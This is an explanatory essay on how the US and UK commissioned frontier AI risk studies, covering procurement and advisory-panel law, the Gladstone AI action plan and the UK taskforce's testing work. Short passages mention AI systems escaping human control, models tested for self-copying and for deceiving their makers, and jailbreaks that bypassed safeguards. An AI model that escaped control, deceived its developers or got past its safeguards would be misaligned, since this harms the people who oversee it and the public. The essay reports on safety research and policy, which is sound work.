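# How governments commission frontier AI risk studies: contractors, in-house taskforces, advisory panels and official disclaimers

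## How governments obtain outside advice on AI risk

A commissioned study is an assessment that a government requests and funds, or whose authors it appoints. Governments have long ordered such studies on subjects like nuclear safety and climate change. Since 2022, several have done so on the dangers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. General-purpose systems can write, program, translate and answer questions, unlike single-task software such as face recognition. A system that was at the frontier in early 2023 is far behind it now. Some official documents use "advanced AI" for roughly the same thing as "frontier AI".

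*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) traces the political urgency to the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Officials then had too little evidence to judge how worried to be. Nobody systematically collected information on what the systems could do, and private companies guarded much of the important data. Researchers published much of the best work without peer review because the field moved too fast for journals. Most of the people who knew how to train and test the largest models worked for a handful of companies, and some worked in universities. Even officials with enough scientific training to follow the papers might be unable to say whether a particular model was dangerous.

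In 2023, a security official might have asked whether an AI system could help someone with little training build a biological weapon. Answering that question takes people who know which steps amateurs fail at, people who know how to get the most out of a model, and access to the model, preferably without the filters that companies add before release. Few government offices had all three. A government that lacked them could pay a firm for the answer, hire people to find it, or appoint a panel to consider it, and that choice largely determines who controls the result.

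### Buying the answer from a contractor

A contractor is an outside firm that the government pays to do specified work, as the US State Department paid Gladstone AI. American law requires federal agencies to seek full and open competition, so that any responsible firm may make an offer. The agency publishes a description of the work and the criteria for judging offers, then picks a winner. Exceptions to full competition include urgent needs and work that only one firm can do. For small purchases (up to $250,000 in 2022), agencies may use simpler procedures with less competition.

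The details are in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which the US government is rewriting. According to George Mason University's *The Revolutionary Overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026), the new part on competition focuses on the statutory requirement and removes some of the prescriptive rules around it. The SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small firms inside the federal government, listed that part among the proposed rules open for comment until July 23, 2026. The 2022 and 2023 contracts came under the older, longer version.

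For the weapon question, an official writes a statement of work that sets out the question, the deadline and the documents the firm must deliver. This is the study's mandate, which defines what the assessors may examine, conclude and recommend. If the official asks for "risks and a plan of action", the firm will produce policy recommendations, but to find out whether a model can supply a missing step in growing a pathogen, it has to run something closer to an experiment.

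The agency pays the firm, often in instalments as it accepts each document. The firm can interview employees of AI companies and test models that are on sale, but its contract gives it no power over those companies, so the study omits whatever they decline to show. Officials normally comment on drafts. How much they can change the conclusions depends on the terms of the contract and on how much the firm wants another contract.

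Publication depends on the rights that the government and the contractor each hold in the text. In Subpart 27.4 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, "unlimited rights" means that the government may use, reproduce and distribute the material to the public in any manner and for any purpose. The standard contract clause also lets the contractor publish what it first produced under the contract, even if the agency would prefer otherwise, unless the contract provides differently. For sensitive work, an agency can insert a stricter clause that requires the contractor to get written permission before publishing. Secrecy law overrides these terms if the study contains classified information.

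### Hiring people to find it

With an in-house taskforce, the government does the assessment itself, using specialists it employs or borrows. The UK's Frontier AI Taskforce of 2023 is the best-known example. Ordinary recruitment is slow for this purpose. In Britain, the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires departments to select civil servants on merit through fair and open competition, with exceptions for some short appointments and for secondments.

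A secondment is a temporary loan of a person to government from a university, company or other body. The lender and the department agree on how long the loan lasts, who pays the salary, and what the person may see and take away. The person typically remains the lender's employee, and the department reimburses some or all of the cost. In the United States, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, state and local governments and certain non-profit bodies for up to two years, with a possible two-year extension. Ordinary companies cannot lend people under the act.

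In an in-house taskforce, a minister or the team's head sets the question about weapons that the team will study. If early tests show that it was the wrong question, the specialists can reword it without amending a contract. Members with security clearances have an advantage on this subject because they can compare a model's answers with classified information about weapons programmes. The government pays the team, except for any part of a seconded member's salary that their usual employer still covers. Colleagues, other departments and sometimes the company that provided the model will see the draft.

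The department decides what to change and what to publish. A specialist who thinks an editor has softened a finding has few ways to tell anyone, because both staff and borrowed staff have duties of confidentiality. The American law on advisory committees doesn't open the process to outsiders either, because it excludes any group that consists wholly of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees.

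### Appointing a panel

An advisory panel is a group of appointed experts who advise the government without being regular staff. In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA) governs federal panels. Stuessy and Marchsteiner's overview for Congress, *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (2024), traces the law to complaints that committees had multiplied and that the public could not see how they worked. Agencies reported 1,021 FACA committees in fiscal year 2023.

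The Federal Advisory Committee Act applies when the president or an agency sets up or uses a group to obtain advice and at least one member comes from outside the federal government. Under the text in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *5 U.S.C. Chapter 10 (FACA)* (2024), a committee cannot meet until the agency has filed a charter that states the committee's objectives, duties, expected cost and number of meetings. The committee expires after two years unless it is renewed or a statute sets another term. An agency that wants a committee on its own authority must also show in writing that the committee is essential and that the agency cannot get the information elsewhere.

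FACA calls for membership that is "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and for safeguards against inappropriate influence by the appointing authority or any special interest. These passages instruct Congress on how to write committee laws, and the act extends them to agency heads "to the extent they are applicable". The current regulation, *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (eCFR, 2025), directs agencies to consider which groups the advice might affect and to recruit widely. In practice, though, balance depends heavily on the agency's judgement, because the agency head ordinarily picks the members, who serve at that person's pleasure, and the regulation creates no right enforceable in court. A challenger would have to rely on the act itself.

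A federal agency must normally announce each advisory committee meeting at least seven days ahead, admit the public and accept written statements. The committee keeps detailed minutes, and its records, including working papers and drafts, are open to inspection, subject to the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act. A designated federal officer approves the agenda (except for presidential committees), attends every meeting and may adjourn it. The General Services Administration, which oversees the system, rewrote the regulation in December 2025 to remove portions that it said the Federal Advisory Committee Act did not require. The requirements for open meetings and open records remain because they are in the Act.

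If an agency puts the weapon question to an advisory committee, the agency writes the charter and its officer controls the agenda. Members may work unpaid, and regulations cap what an agency can pay them. Any citizen can in principle read the draft, but much of the useful evidence would be classified, and the agency head can close a meeting for that reason by giving a written explanation. The committee then has to give the public only a yearly summary of its activities. The openness rules are therefore weakest on the kind of question that a security official would most want a panel to answer.

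The agency chooses the panel's members, but the panel decides the wording of its report, and nothing in the act lets the agency rewrite it. Copies of the final report go to the Library of Congress for public use, again subject to the information exemptions. Only the president or a federal officer can decide what action to take. When a presidential committee issues a public report, the president or a delegate must tell Congress within a year what action will follow or why none will. The act sets no such deadline for responding to an ordinary department's advisers.

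Several kinds of expert group escape these rules:

- The Central Intelligence Agency's committees are exempt, and the Director of National Intelligence can exempt others on security grounds.
- Officials may hold workshops or roundtables to collect individual opinions, provided that they do not seek a collective recommendation.
- A contractor may convene its own experts. The Code of Federal Regulations (2017) named contractors as an example of outside bodies whose groups fall outside the act if the executive branch does not manage or control them, and the current rule keeps the exemption in shorter form.
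- Panels that advise state governments are outside the act, which is why it does not reach California's working group on frontier models.
- Committees of the National Academy of Sciences follow separate conditions. An agency may not use their advice if it managed or controlled the committee, and the academy must publish the names of appointees and let the public comment on them.

International panels have no equivalent of FACA, so governments write new rules for each one. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, governments commissioned the first international report on the safety of advanced AI. Pouget and colleagues report that the UK set the procedure on its own, giving the chair full editorial control and allowing an expert panel with representatives of thirty countries, the EU and the UN to comment and record dissent. The writers relied on published sources and could not use classified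 or proprietary data, which is a serious limitation for questions about weapons.

### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

A study can follow all the rules of its commissioning route and still persuade nobody. Research on science advice suggests possible reasons. Cash, Clark and colleagues argued in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) that efforts to put science to use work better when the information is credible, salient and legitimate at once. Their earlier working paper, *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002), defines these terms more fully.

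Credibility concerns whether people see the information as scientifically plausible and technically adequate. Most readers of an AI risk study, including ministers, cannot check the science themselves, so they judge it by who took part and which organisations backed it. Salience is relevance to a decision that somebody faces. Information lacks salience if it comes too early, too late or at the wrong scale. For example, a careful two-year study of the weapon question may describe a model that its maker has already withdrawn. Legitimacy is the perception that the process was fair and took account of the interests and views of those concerned. It depends on who took part, who chose them and how the organisers handled objections.

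Different audiences can judge all three qualities differently, so a study can have plenty of legitimacy with one government and none with another. Cash and colleagues also hold that each quality has a threshold. If a study falls below one threshold, strength in the other two qualities will probably not make up for it. Their example of missing salience is the Global Biodiversity Assessment. It was intended for the parties to a treaty, who largely ignored it because the scientists had asked questions that did not interest them. Their example of weak legitimacy is the early years of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, when participants from developing countries objected to how few of their scientists were involved.

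If officials help frame the question about weapons, they are more likely to get an answer they can use, but critics are more likely to suspect that they steered it. A study done without their involvement looks more independent but is more likely to answer the wrong question, even if it does so elegantly. A wider membership makes a panel look fairer but can blur its subject. Contracts and in-house teams put the commissioning officials close to the work, while a FACA panel tries to gain legitimacy through balance and open records, which makes it somewhat slower.

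The framework may not fully apply to frontier AI, because its cases come from water management, farming, fisheries and El Niño forecasts, where the evidence was seldom secret and the subject of study did not belong to a few companies. The researchers claim that thresholds exist but do not say where they lie, so the tests are useful for questioning a study but poor at predicting whether it will be used. Anyone looking back at a neglected report can find some quality it lacked. *Under what conditions is science considered relevant and authoritative in policymaking?*, a paper by Oliver and Pearce for the British Academy, also concludes that perceptions of these qualities determine whether evidence gets used, though it relies on Cash and colleagues for this. Writing about climate assessments, the National Academies add that credibility among scientists may be enough when scientific consensus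 is the only aim, but that a politically charged assessment has to convince a wider public.

### Uptake and official distancing

Uptake means traceable use of a study in a law, decision, budget, institution or further commission. A new law that matches a study's recommendation is weaker evidence, because several other groups may have made the same recommendation. The definition also misses influence that outsiders can't trace, such as when an official changes a briefing because of a study.

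Official distancing is how a government marks a study it commissioned as not its own position. It usually does this with a disclaimer, a sentence in the report about whose views it does or does not represent. A department can also leave publication to the contractor or decline to endorse the findings. Disclaimers are so common that they are little evidence of whether anyone disagreed. For example, Harvard's Kennedy School put one on the working paper in which Cash and colleagues defined their three tests. An agency can also disclaim a report and still copy one of its recommendations into a rule.

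## The case for hiring an outside firm: the US State Department and Gladstone AI

The case for a contractor starts with the government's shortage of AI experts. In 2022, hiring them would have required money, posts and a minister's support. A small firm that already knows the subject can start work while the department is still deciding which of its offices should be responsible. Jeremie Harris runs Gladstone AI, the State Department's contractor. In VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines*, he argues that technical people and policymakers have to close the gap between them much faster on AI than in other fields. He also says that the US government needed advice independent of both the big technology companies and ideological groups, and that he saw nobody else offering it.

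Outside consultants may also hear more than officials would. An engineer who thinks their employer neglects safety might talk freely to a consultant they already know, but takes a risk by telling a federal employee, who may have to record it or act on it. Harris told GZERO's *Avoiding extinction* that conversations with friends at the leading AI companies, including OpenAI, had shaped his views before the government showed much interest.

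An outside firm can also publish proposals that would be politically difficult for officials to make. If State Department officials had proposed prison terms for publishing an AI model, Congress and foreign governments would have read the proposal as American policy. A firm can make the same proposal in its own name, with a disclaimer on the first page. This lets officials who privately agree circulate the idea with little political risk.

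### From briefings to a tender

Jeremie Harris and his brother Edouard had founded several AI startups before Gladstone. They told VentureBeat that OpenAI's GPT-2 first worried them in 2019, and that GPT-3 confirmed their concern a year later by showing how much a language model improves with just more data and computing power. The brothers left their company and spent a year doing research and briefing defence officials in the United States, Canada and Britain. They founded Gladstone with Mark Beall, who had worked at the Defense Department. VentureBeat dates the founding to 2022 and GZERO to 2021.

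The search for a client was slow. Time's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI* reports that the brothers began briefing US officials in 2021, and that many early attendees agreed the risks were significant but said another team was responsible for them. Late that year Gladstone reached the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which works on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers and has a mandate to examine emerging technologies with other agencies. Gladstone had worked out which part of the government was responsible for AI risk, which no official had done. This was a useful service, but it also meant that the department first learned about the subject from a company that sells advice on it.

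On 26 October 2022 the bureau invited proposals through the State Department's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research and Development (R&D) Safety and Security* (2022), which offered a single award of up to $250,000. Any nonprofit, university or company based in the United States could apply by 28 November. Gladstone, a company of four people, won the open competition. It had already briefed the bureau, so it knew better than most bidders what the bureau wanted.

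News accounts call the award a contract, and Time, citing public records, reports a federal contract of $250,000, but the notice advertised a cooperative agreement. Under American law, an agency uses a procurement contract to buy something for its own use, and a cooperative agreement to support work of public benefit in which its own staff expect to take a substantial part. If the bureau signed what it had advertised, the rules for federal grants governed the study instead of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, even though Gladstone in practice did a contractor's job. The grant rules normally leave copyright with the recipient, while the agency keeps a licence to reproduce and publish the work for federal purposes.

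Accounts of the date also differ. Time and GZERO put the commission in November 2022. Gladstone's own page, quoted in beSpacific's *An Action Plan to increase the safety and security of advanced AI*, gives October, and VentureBeat reports that the work itself began that month. The notice explains most of the difference. The bureau asked for proposals in October and accepted them until two days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it could hardly have picked a winner much before December. In the finished report, *Defense in Depth*, Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) write that they took thirteen months to develop the plan, which they delivered on 26 February 2024. That puts the start in late January 2023. Most likely, the bureau called for proposals in October, chose a winner around the turn of the year and paid for work from January.

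The bureau therefore asked its question before ChatGPT made the subject popular, which is good evidence that contracting lets a government start early. But producing a long report used up much of the head start. By the time Gladstone delivered it, ChatGPT had been on the market for fifteen months, and President Biden had signed an executive order that made companies report their largest training runs.

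The Gladstone report was cheap. Its $250,000 price comes to about $83,000 for each of its three authors over thirteen months, before expenses. *AI Safety Action Plan*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by someone who had read the summary and skimmed the rest, called the report surprisingly polished for so few authors.

### What the bureau asked for and what it received

Time reports that the study was meant to help the bureau decide whether to add AI to the list of risks it monitors. The department did not tell the magazine the outcome. In the notice, the bureau asked for a comprehensive assessment of the proliferation and security risks of advanced AI, particularly during research and development. It wanted bidders to cover deliberate harm and accidents, including misalignment, which is when an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. The term was unusual in a government tender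 in 2022. The published description mentions no new laws or agencies, although the full solicitation set out the scope of work in more detail.

Gladstone appears to have done the assessment first. Harris and colleagues cite an earlier document from 2023, "Deliverable 2", which surveyed AI technologies and research trends and had sections on the risks and the main companies. An official deciding whether to monitor AI would have needed something like that survey, but the last deliverable went much further.

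Time put the version delivered to the department at 247 pages. Gladstone published an executive summary on 11 March 2024 and sent the full report to people who requested it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz requested a copy and gives its length as 284 pages, or 161 without the references, appendices and acknowledgements (*On the Gladstone Report*, 2024). Many people who argued about the plan had probably read only a summary.

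The authors concentrate on two dangers. Weaponization covers the use of AI to design or carry out biological, chemical or cyber attacks. Loss of control is the possibility that a very capable system escapes human efforts to contain it. They connect the second danger to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that outperforms humans in every economically and strategically relevant domain. They argue that competition makes both dangers worse, since the first company to build AGI expects to collect most of the profits and has little immediate reason to spend on safety. Their remedy has five "lines of effort":

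- Over the next one to three years, the executive branch would set up an AI Observatory to follow the field, impose interim safeguards on developers, create a task force to oversee those safeguards and control the supply chain for advanced AI.
- Agencies would train their staff, agree on the warning signs of an AI emergency and write contingency plans.
- The government would pay for research on AI safety, including ways to keep AGI-level systems under control, and would write safety and security standards.
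- In the longer term, Congress would create a Frontier AI Systems Administration that could make rules and license developers. It would also pass civil and criminal liability rules and define emergency powers.
- The United States would seek to put the safeguards into international law, with an International AI Agency to verify them and an agreement among allies to limit the spread of advanced AI technology.

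The Observatory and the warning signs come close to what the bureau had asked about. Most of the rest lay outside the bureau's power, and the fourth line needed Congress. In the terms of Cash and colleagues, the plan had little salience for the office that paid for it, because so much of it concerned decisions that office would never make. Gladstone could reasonably reply that a firm that studies a risk and concludes monitoring won't be enough serves its client badly by recommending only monitoring.

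### The limit on training compute

The proposal that drew most attention was to regulate AI models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Compute is a rough guide to capability, and a regulator can estimate it from the number of chips and the time they run, before anyone knows what the model can do. Harris and colleagues want a new agency to set one level above which companies would need permission to train and deploy a model, and a higher one above which training would be illegal.

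The full report illustrates this with four tiers. The table gives them as Mowshowitz read them, along with the starting points he would have chosen. The "weights" are the numbers a model learns during training, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model.

| Tier | Example start (operations) | What it would mean | Mowshowitz's start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below Tier 2 | Developers may publish the weights | Below Tier 2 |
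| 2 | 10²³ | Developers check the model on a standard exam; a score of 70% moves it to Tier 3 | 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 10²⁴ | Developers must protect the weights and not release them | 10²⁵ at the lowest, more likely 10²⁶ |
| 4 | 10²⁵ | Too dangerous to develop for now | 10²⁷ at the lowest, more likely 10²⁸ |

Mowshowitz cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4. If so, the highest tier would have covered a model that people were already using every day. He approves of the tiered structure but thinks these thresholds would mean going backwards, and that nobody had the evidence to justify that. Time, however, described the example threshold as just above GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. The two accounts agree only if GPT-4 took less compute than the estimate.

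A co-author replied in the comments under Mowshowitz's post that every number in the report was an example, meant to show how a regulator could calculate consistent thresholds, because any fixed figure would soon be out of date. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but rightly said that readers would treat the numbers as a proposal anyway. The report could have avoided some of the trouble by repeating the warning beside each table.

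The thresholds are based on what Harris and colleagues call an AI breakout timeline, the time an actor would need to train a system from scratch to match the current state of the art. The term comes from nuclear arms control, where breakout time means how long a country would need to make enough material for one bomb. The example regime targets a breakout time of 18 months for a model equivalent to GPT-4, under worst-case assumptions, to give officials time to notice and respond.

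Breakout time is the compute needed for the model divided by the rate at which the actor can compute. GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. An actor who needs eighteen months, or about 4.7 × 10⁷ seconds, to perform that many can do about 4.4 × 10¹⁷ a second. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, has a rated peak of around 10¹⁵ operations a second. The actor would therefore have some 450 of these chips running at full speed, or about 1,300 running at a third of it, as they might in practice. These inputs are only an illustration, and Gladstone's worst case may use others. On these figures, a regulator would have to keep track of any unlicensed group with more than a thousand or so good chips.

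The calculation is fragile. If researchers find a way to train an equally good model with half the compute, the same actor needs only nine months. To restore the 18 months, the regulator has to halve the number of chips it tolerates, and then halve it again after the next such improvement. Harris and colleagues concede, in passages that Time quotes, that controlling compute could eventually become impractical. They suggest that the agency explore blocking the publication of research that makes training more efficient, but add that this may hurt the American industry and prove unworkable. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post pointed out that a legal limit on compute also gives researchers a strong reason to use less of it, which makes compute a worse measure of danger.

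### How good the evidence is

Harris and colleagues open their executive summary by claiming that advanced AI is creating entirely new categories of risk comparable to weapons of mass destruction. The four sources they cite are their own 2023 survey, a 2019 theoretical paper on why optimal strategies tend to involve seeking power, and a tweet and Senate testimony, both by founders of the AI company Anthropic. An executive summary doesn't have to make the whole argument, but for a claim this large, it relies heavily on the firm itself and one AI company.

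The interviews were meant to fill gaps in the literature. Gladstone spoke with more than 200 people from three governments, cloud providers, safety organisations and the frontier AI companies. Harris, describing his own firm's work, told GZERO that it sought out company leaders, sceptics and worried researchers. Gladstone also held workshops at which weapons experts from across the US government challenged its analysis and recommendations. Few academics could have arranged such workshops, which are probably the best reason for having a security bureau as the client.

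Mowshowitz already shared most of Gladstone's worries but found its presentation of the interviews unconvincing. The report supports its claim that companies lack the means to prevent a loss of control with accounts from three people. He wrote that a sceptic could fairly assume these were the three most worried people out of 200. One of them described a company testing newly enhanced autonomous agents without monitoring or controls. Mowshowitz thought this was a terrible precedent, but that the danger at the time was probably small. He wanted to know what share of the interviewees thought their employer was unprepared.

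Anonymity persuaded people to talk to Gladstone, but it also stops anyone from checking what they said. A reader can't tell whether three alarming quotations describe three companies or one. Gladstone could still have asked every company employee it met the same few questions and published the totals without naming anyone. Its failure to do so is the main defect in its method, because confidential accounts were what an outside firm was best placed to obtain.

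Gladstone published numerical answers to one question, which asked technical sources for the chance that AI would lead to "global and irreversible effects" during 2024. The answers ranged from 4% to 20%. Krietzberg (2024), in *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*, reported that one of the Harrises had written on X that they surveyed only "5-10" people. Harris called the 20% figure somewhat anomalous but said that the people working on the most advanced systems had consistently given higher numbers. With so few respondents, that pattern could easily be chance, and the people closest to the technology may also be the most impressed by it.

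The wording was also loose. Mowshowitz wondered whether an AI campaign that swung a presidential election would count as global and irreversible. If the phrase meant a disaster with a thousand deaths or $200 billion in damage, his own estimate would have been near the low end of the range, but 4% to 20% for human extinction within a year would have made no sense to him. The year passed without an AI disaster of that kind, which doesn't settle much, because even a 20% estimate implies an 80% chance of no disaster. The estimates show that some well-placed people were worried, but they can't support a policy that depends on the size of the risk.

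Gladstone acknowledged the largest gap in its case. Krietzberg, who read the full report, quotes the firm's statement that there is "no direct empirical evidence that a future AGI system will behave dangerously". Gladstone says there is no such evidence for safe behaviour either, so it relies on theory and on experiments with weaker systems, a method with "significant limitations". It also says that the companies predicting AGI within a few years may have reasons to exaggerate. In the summary, it calls the timing and degree of the risk highly uncertain and says that some of its recommendations "may be flawed" and need vetting by experts.

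Critics considered the lack of evidence decisive. In discussing the report, Krietzberg quotes an earlier remark by Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had advised the White House on technology, that "There's no science in X risk", meaning the risk of human extinction. Venkatasubramanian wanted governments to address the harms AI was already causing. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, was milder. He saw a lot of hype and some real threats, doubted that AGI was near and liked the proposal to secure the supply chain.

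The admission is less damaging than it sounds, since nobody can have direct evidence about a machine that doesn't exist. An engineer planning the first bridge of a new type also lacks direct evidence about it, but has tested materials and a theory that has predicted how other bridges behave. In early 2024 nobody had an equivalent theory for AGI. That leaves the argument from caution, in which Harris and colleagues hold that a plan needs a wide margin of safety when an outcome may be severe, uncertain and irreversible. This supports spending on monitoring, research and emergency planning, which cost little if the fear proves groundless. It is much weaker support for a ban on training, which would cost a great deal.

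### Objections to the plan

Greg Allen, who directs an AI programme at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Time that the government was extremely unlikely to adopt the proposed ban on large training runs. American policy then used compute thresholds to trigger reporting and other requirements, and he expected no change without some outside shock. Mowshowitz replied that Allen would probably have said the same about a reporting threshold a year or two earlier. Gladstone kept arguing for its proposals in public, as a contractor can. In June 2024, Gladstone AI (2024) announced a policy guide for Congress based on the plan. Its main requests were for licensing, liability and whistleblower protections.

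Allen also worried about the proposal to outlaw publishing powerful models' weights, because American law has limited reach and developers who want to publish might move to Europe. Edouard Harris conceded that open publication is generally good for the world and said that he and his co-authors had spent a lot of time looking for a way around the recommendation. They kept it because users can easily and cheaply strip the safety features from a published model, and the publisher can't take the model back.

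The authors say that their rules would leave most American AI work alone, that some loss of competitiveness is worth accepting to avoid risking a catastrophe, and that better security would stop foreign rivals from stealing American models. Mowshowitz found this persuasive in principle, but he expected the example thresholds to gravely harm American competitiveness by driving developers abroad, mostly to Britain and other friendly countries.

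He also listed objections that the report does not address. Governments often regulate badly, and the law that Congress passes is rarely the one its designers had in mind. Large companies learn to use a licensing system to their advantage, even one that at first restrains them. Mowshowitz thought the plan worth pursuing despite both problems, but a study that proposes a new federal regulator ought to discuss how such regulators fail. Gladstone also wants the United States and its allies to control the supply of chips and wants worldwide safeguards, but Mowshowitz found no explanation of why China would accept that arrangement or how it would work if China refused.

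## The case for building a team inside government: the UK taskforce and its successors

Gladstone learned about the AI companies' most advanced work mainly by talking to people who knew it. While the firm was writing its report, the British government was hiring researchers to test the models themselves. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of the new team in June 2023 and explained its purpose in the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report (2023). An AI system that gets better at writing software might help people carry out cyberattacks, and one that gets better at biology might help them make weapons. Officials need technical tests to find out whether either is happening. Hogarth wanted a neutral third party to design and run these tests, because companies that test their own products are "marking their own homework".

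This argument alone would support any independent tester, including a non-profit. ARC Evals, a non-profit, had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release to see whether the models could copy themselves and adapt without human help. But a non-profit can test only what the companies invite it to test. A government has more leverage with the companies, and some of its staff can see classified information.

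Hogarth's other reason for a state team was that governments knew too little to judge anyone's results. He quoted Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who said in May 2023 that nobody in government could get AI right. Hogarth replied that this could not be true if society was to get through the coming years successfully. The argument is weak, because something can be necessary and still be unattainable, but it does explain why he spent his first months on recruitment.

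### Eighteen weeks of hiring

The government had announced the taskforce in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, with an initial £100 million. Ministers also wanted it to help Britain build and adopt large AI models. The September progress report renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce because of the risks Hogarth expected from the most capable systems. Its budget was about five hundred times the price of the Gladstone study, but the comparison is rough because the taskforce had a wider remit.

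The taskforce sat inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. When Hogarth arrived, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his doctorate to join in April, was the only frontier AI researcher among the department's roughly 1,500 civil servants. Hogarth reported jointly to the prime minister and the science secretary. Downing Street also supported the taskforce by releasing Ollie Ilott, who had run the prime minister's domestic private office, to be its director. Hogarth admitted that he was still learning to speak "civil service". Ilott already knew how government worked, and a team of outsiders needs someone who can get posts, computers and clearances from a ministry.

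Hogarth's first advisory board had seven members and mixed AI researchers with security officials. The researchers were Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's work on aligning language models. Anne Keast-Butler directed GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, Matt Collins was a deputy national security adviser, and Alex van Someren was the chief scientific adviser for national security. Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor, chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. Matt Clifford, the vice-chair, was also helping to organise the international AI summit at Bletchley Park that November. Hogarth could simply name the members, whereas an American agency that wanted regular collective advice from such a group would probably have had to file a charter and announce its meetings.

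The researchers joined on different terms. Yarin Gal became research director while keeping his post at Oxford. David Krueger of Cambridge helped plan the research programme in the run-up to the summit. Others had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft and several AI safety organisations. In October the taskforce recruited Jade Leung from OpenAI, where she had led work on governing very advanced AI, and Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on the social harms of AI who ran the non-profit Humane Intelligence. The two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, which designs ways for the public to take part in governing technology, joined on secondment to develop tests for social effects.

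Hogarth measured progress by adding up his researchers' years of experience with frontier AI. The total was 3 years in June 2023, 50 after eleven weeks, and 150 in the second progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), published on 30 October, when the team was eighteen weeks old. A department with one specialist had acquired a working research group in a single summer, but total years of experience is an odd way to measure that growth. A total of 150 could mean thirty people with five years each or fifteen with ten, and it doesn't show whether the team included, say, a microbiologist. Neither report explains how Hogarth counted people who kept another job. Both reports also invited readers to apply for posts, so he had good reason to make the team sound impressive.

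He wrote that persuading leading researchers to join had been the hardest part of the work, because salaries in machine learning had ballooned and the companies also offered prestige and the chance to learn. His answer was "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission." That works well for people who can afford to earn less for a year or two, but less well for keeping them. Three years later, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, still credited the taskforce's successor with drawing top technical people into government on lower salaries than private firms offered. They called those people its most critical asset and warned against overstretching them.

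Hogarth filled the remaining gaps with outside organisations, and by the end of October there were eleven:

- ARC Evals, Redwood Research and the research institute RAND worked on dangers just beyond the abilities of existing models.
- Trail of Bits, a security consultancy, studied how frontier models might affect cyberattacks.
- Apollo Research examined the loss of human control, including whether a model might deceive its makers.
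- OpenMined built technical infrastructure to let researchers in different governments and institutions work on models.
- The Center for AI Safety connected the team with the wider scientific community, and the Collective Intelligence Project lent its founders.
- The remaining three were Gryphon Scientific, Faculty and Advai. Gryphon's specialism was biosecurity, while Faculty and Advai were AI companies.

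So the in-house team was partly a buyer of contractors' work. Unlike at the State Department, the British officials who received the work were specialists who could set a technical question and notice a poor answer. The State Department printed its price in the notice, but the British progress reports give no costs. Hogarth called all eleven organisations partners and published no contract values in either document, so readers can't tell a paid subcontract from a free exchange of ideas.

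The label on the reports is just as vague. The government's website classes both as an "independent report", although their author answered to the prime minister. The taskforce called itself a start-up inside government, but the department's top official was accountable for its spending, Treasury controls applied, ministers answered for it to Parliament, and its recruits were subject to the usual rules on conflicts of interest and on jobs taken after leaving. Hogarth could move faster and had more political backing than most officials, but his legal position was much the same.

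### From taskforce to institute

On 26 October 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that the taskforce's work would continue in a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute. At Bletchley Park the following week, several governments and leading companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, agreed to collaborate on safety tests. The companies had already promised in June to give the taskforce early and deeper access to their models.

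According to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), the team had more than thirty technical researchers by May 2024. Hogarth had previously reported the team's combined years of experience, which is harder to check than a headcount. Gal was still a research director, alongside Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield, and Leung had become chief technology officer. The institute was opening an office in San Francisco, where many of the people it wanted to hire lived, and had agreed to work with its American and Canadian counterparts. It also provided the secretariat for the first international report on AI safety.

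The government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In 2023 the taskforce had recruited Chowdhury partly to study the social effects of AI and had borrowed two people to write tests for them. The government could narrow the subject without amending a contract or refiling a charter. This flexibility helps specialists abandon poor research questions, but it also lets ministers end useful research.

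By October 2026 the institute had also moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, and Henry de Zoete was its director. Irving had become chief scientist at an organisation called Resolution, according to the witness list in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). Unlike a contractor's finished report, a team has to be kept together, which is hard when its members can earn far more elsewhere.

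### What repeated testing adds

A capability test consists of a set of tasks, a way of giving them to the model, and a rule for scoring the answers. For a cyberattack test, the tasks might be practice computers with known weaknesses. The researchers give the model tools and a limit on time or attempts, then record how many computers it breaks into. The institute built a software library called Inspect for running such tests and released it publicly in 2024. If the tasks and scoring stay the same, researchers can compare the next model's score with the last one's. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that other national institutes and independent testers now use Inspect, including some in the United States.

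Gladstone could have run a test once, but repeating it on every new generation of models takes a permanent staff, and testing before release takes agreements with companies that a small firm would struggle to get. The institute had both by early 2024, when it tested a frontier model before its release. That May it published its first technical results, from tests on publicly available models. The models could supply knowledge useful for both good and harm in some fields but struggled in others. Basic "jailbreaks", meaning prompts that get a model to break its safety rules, bypassed their safeguards.

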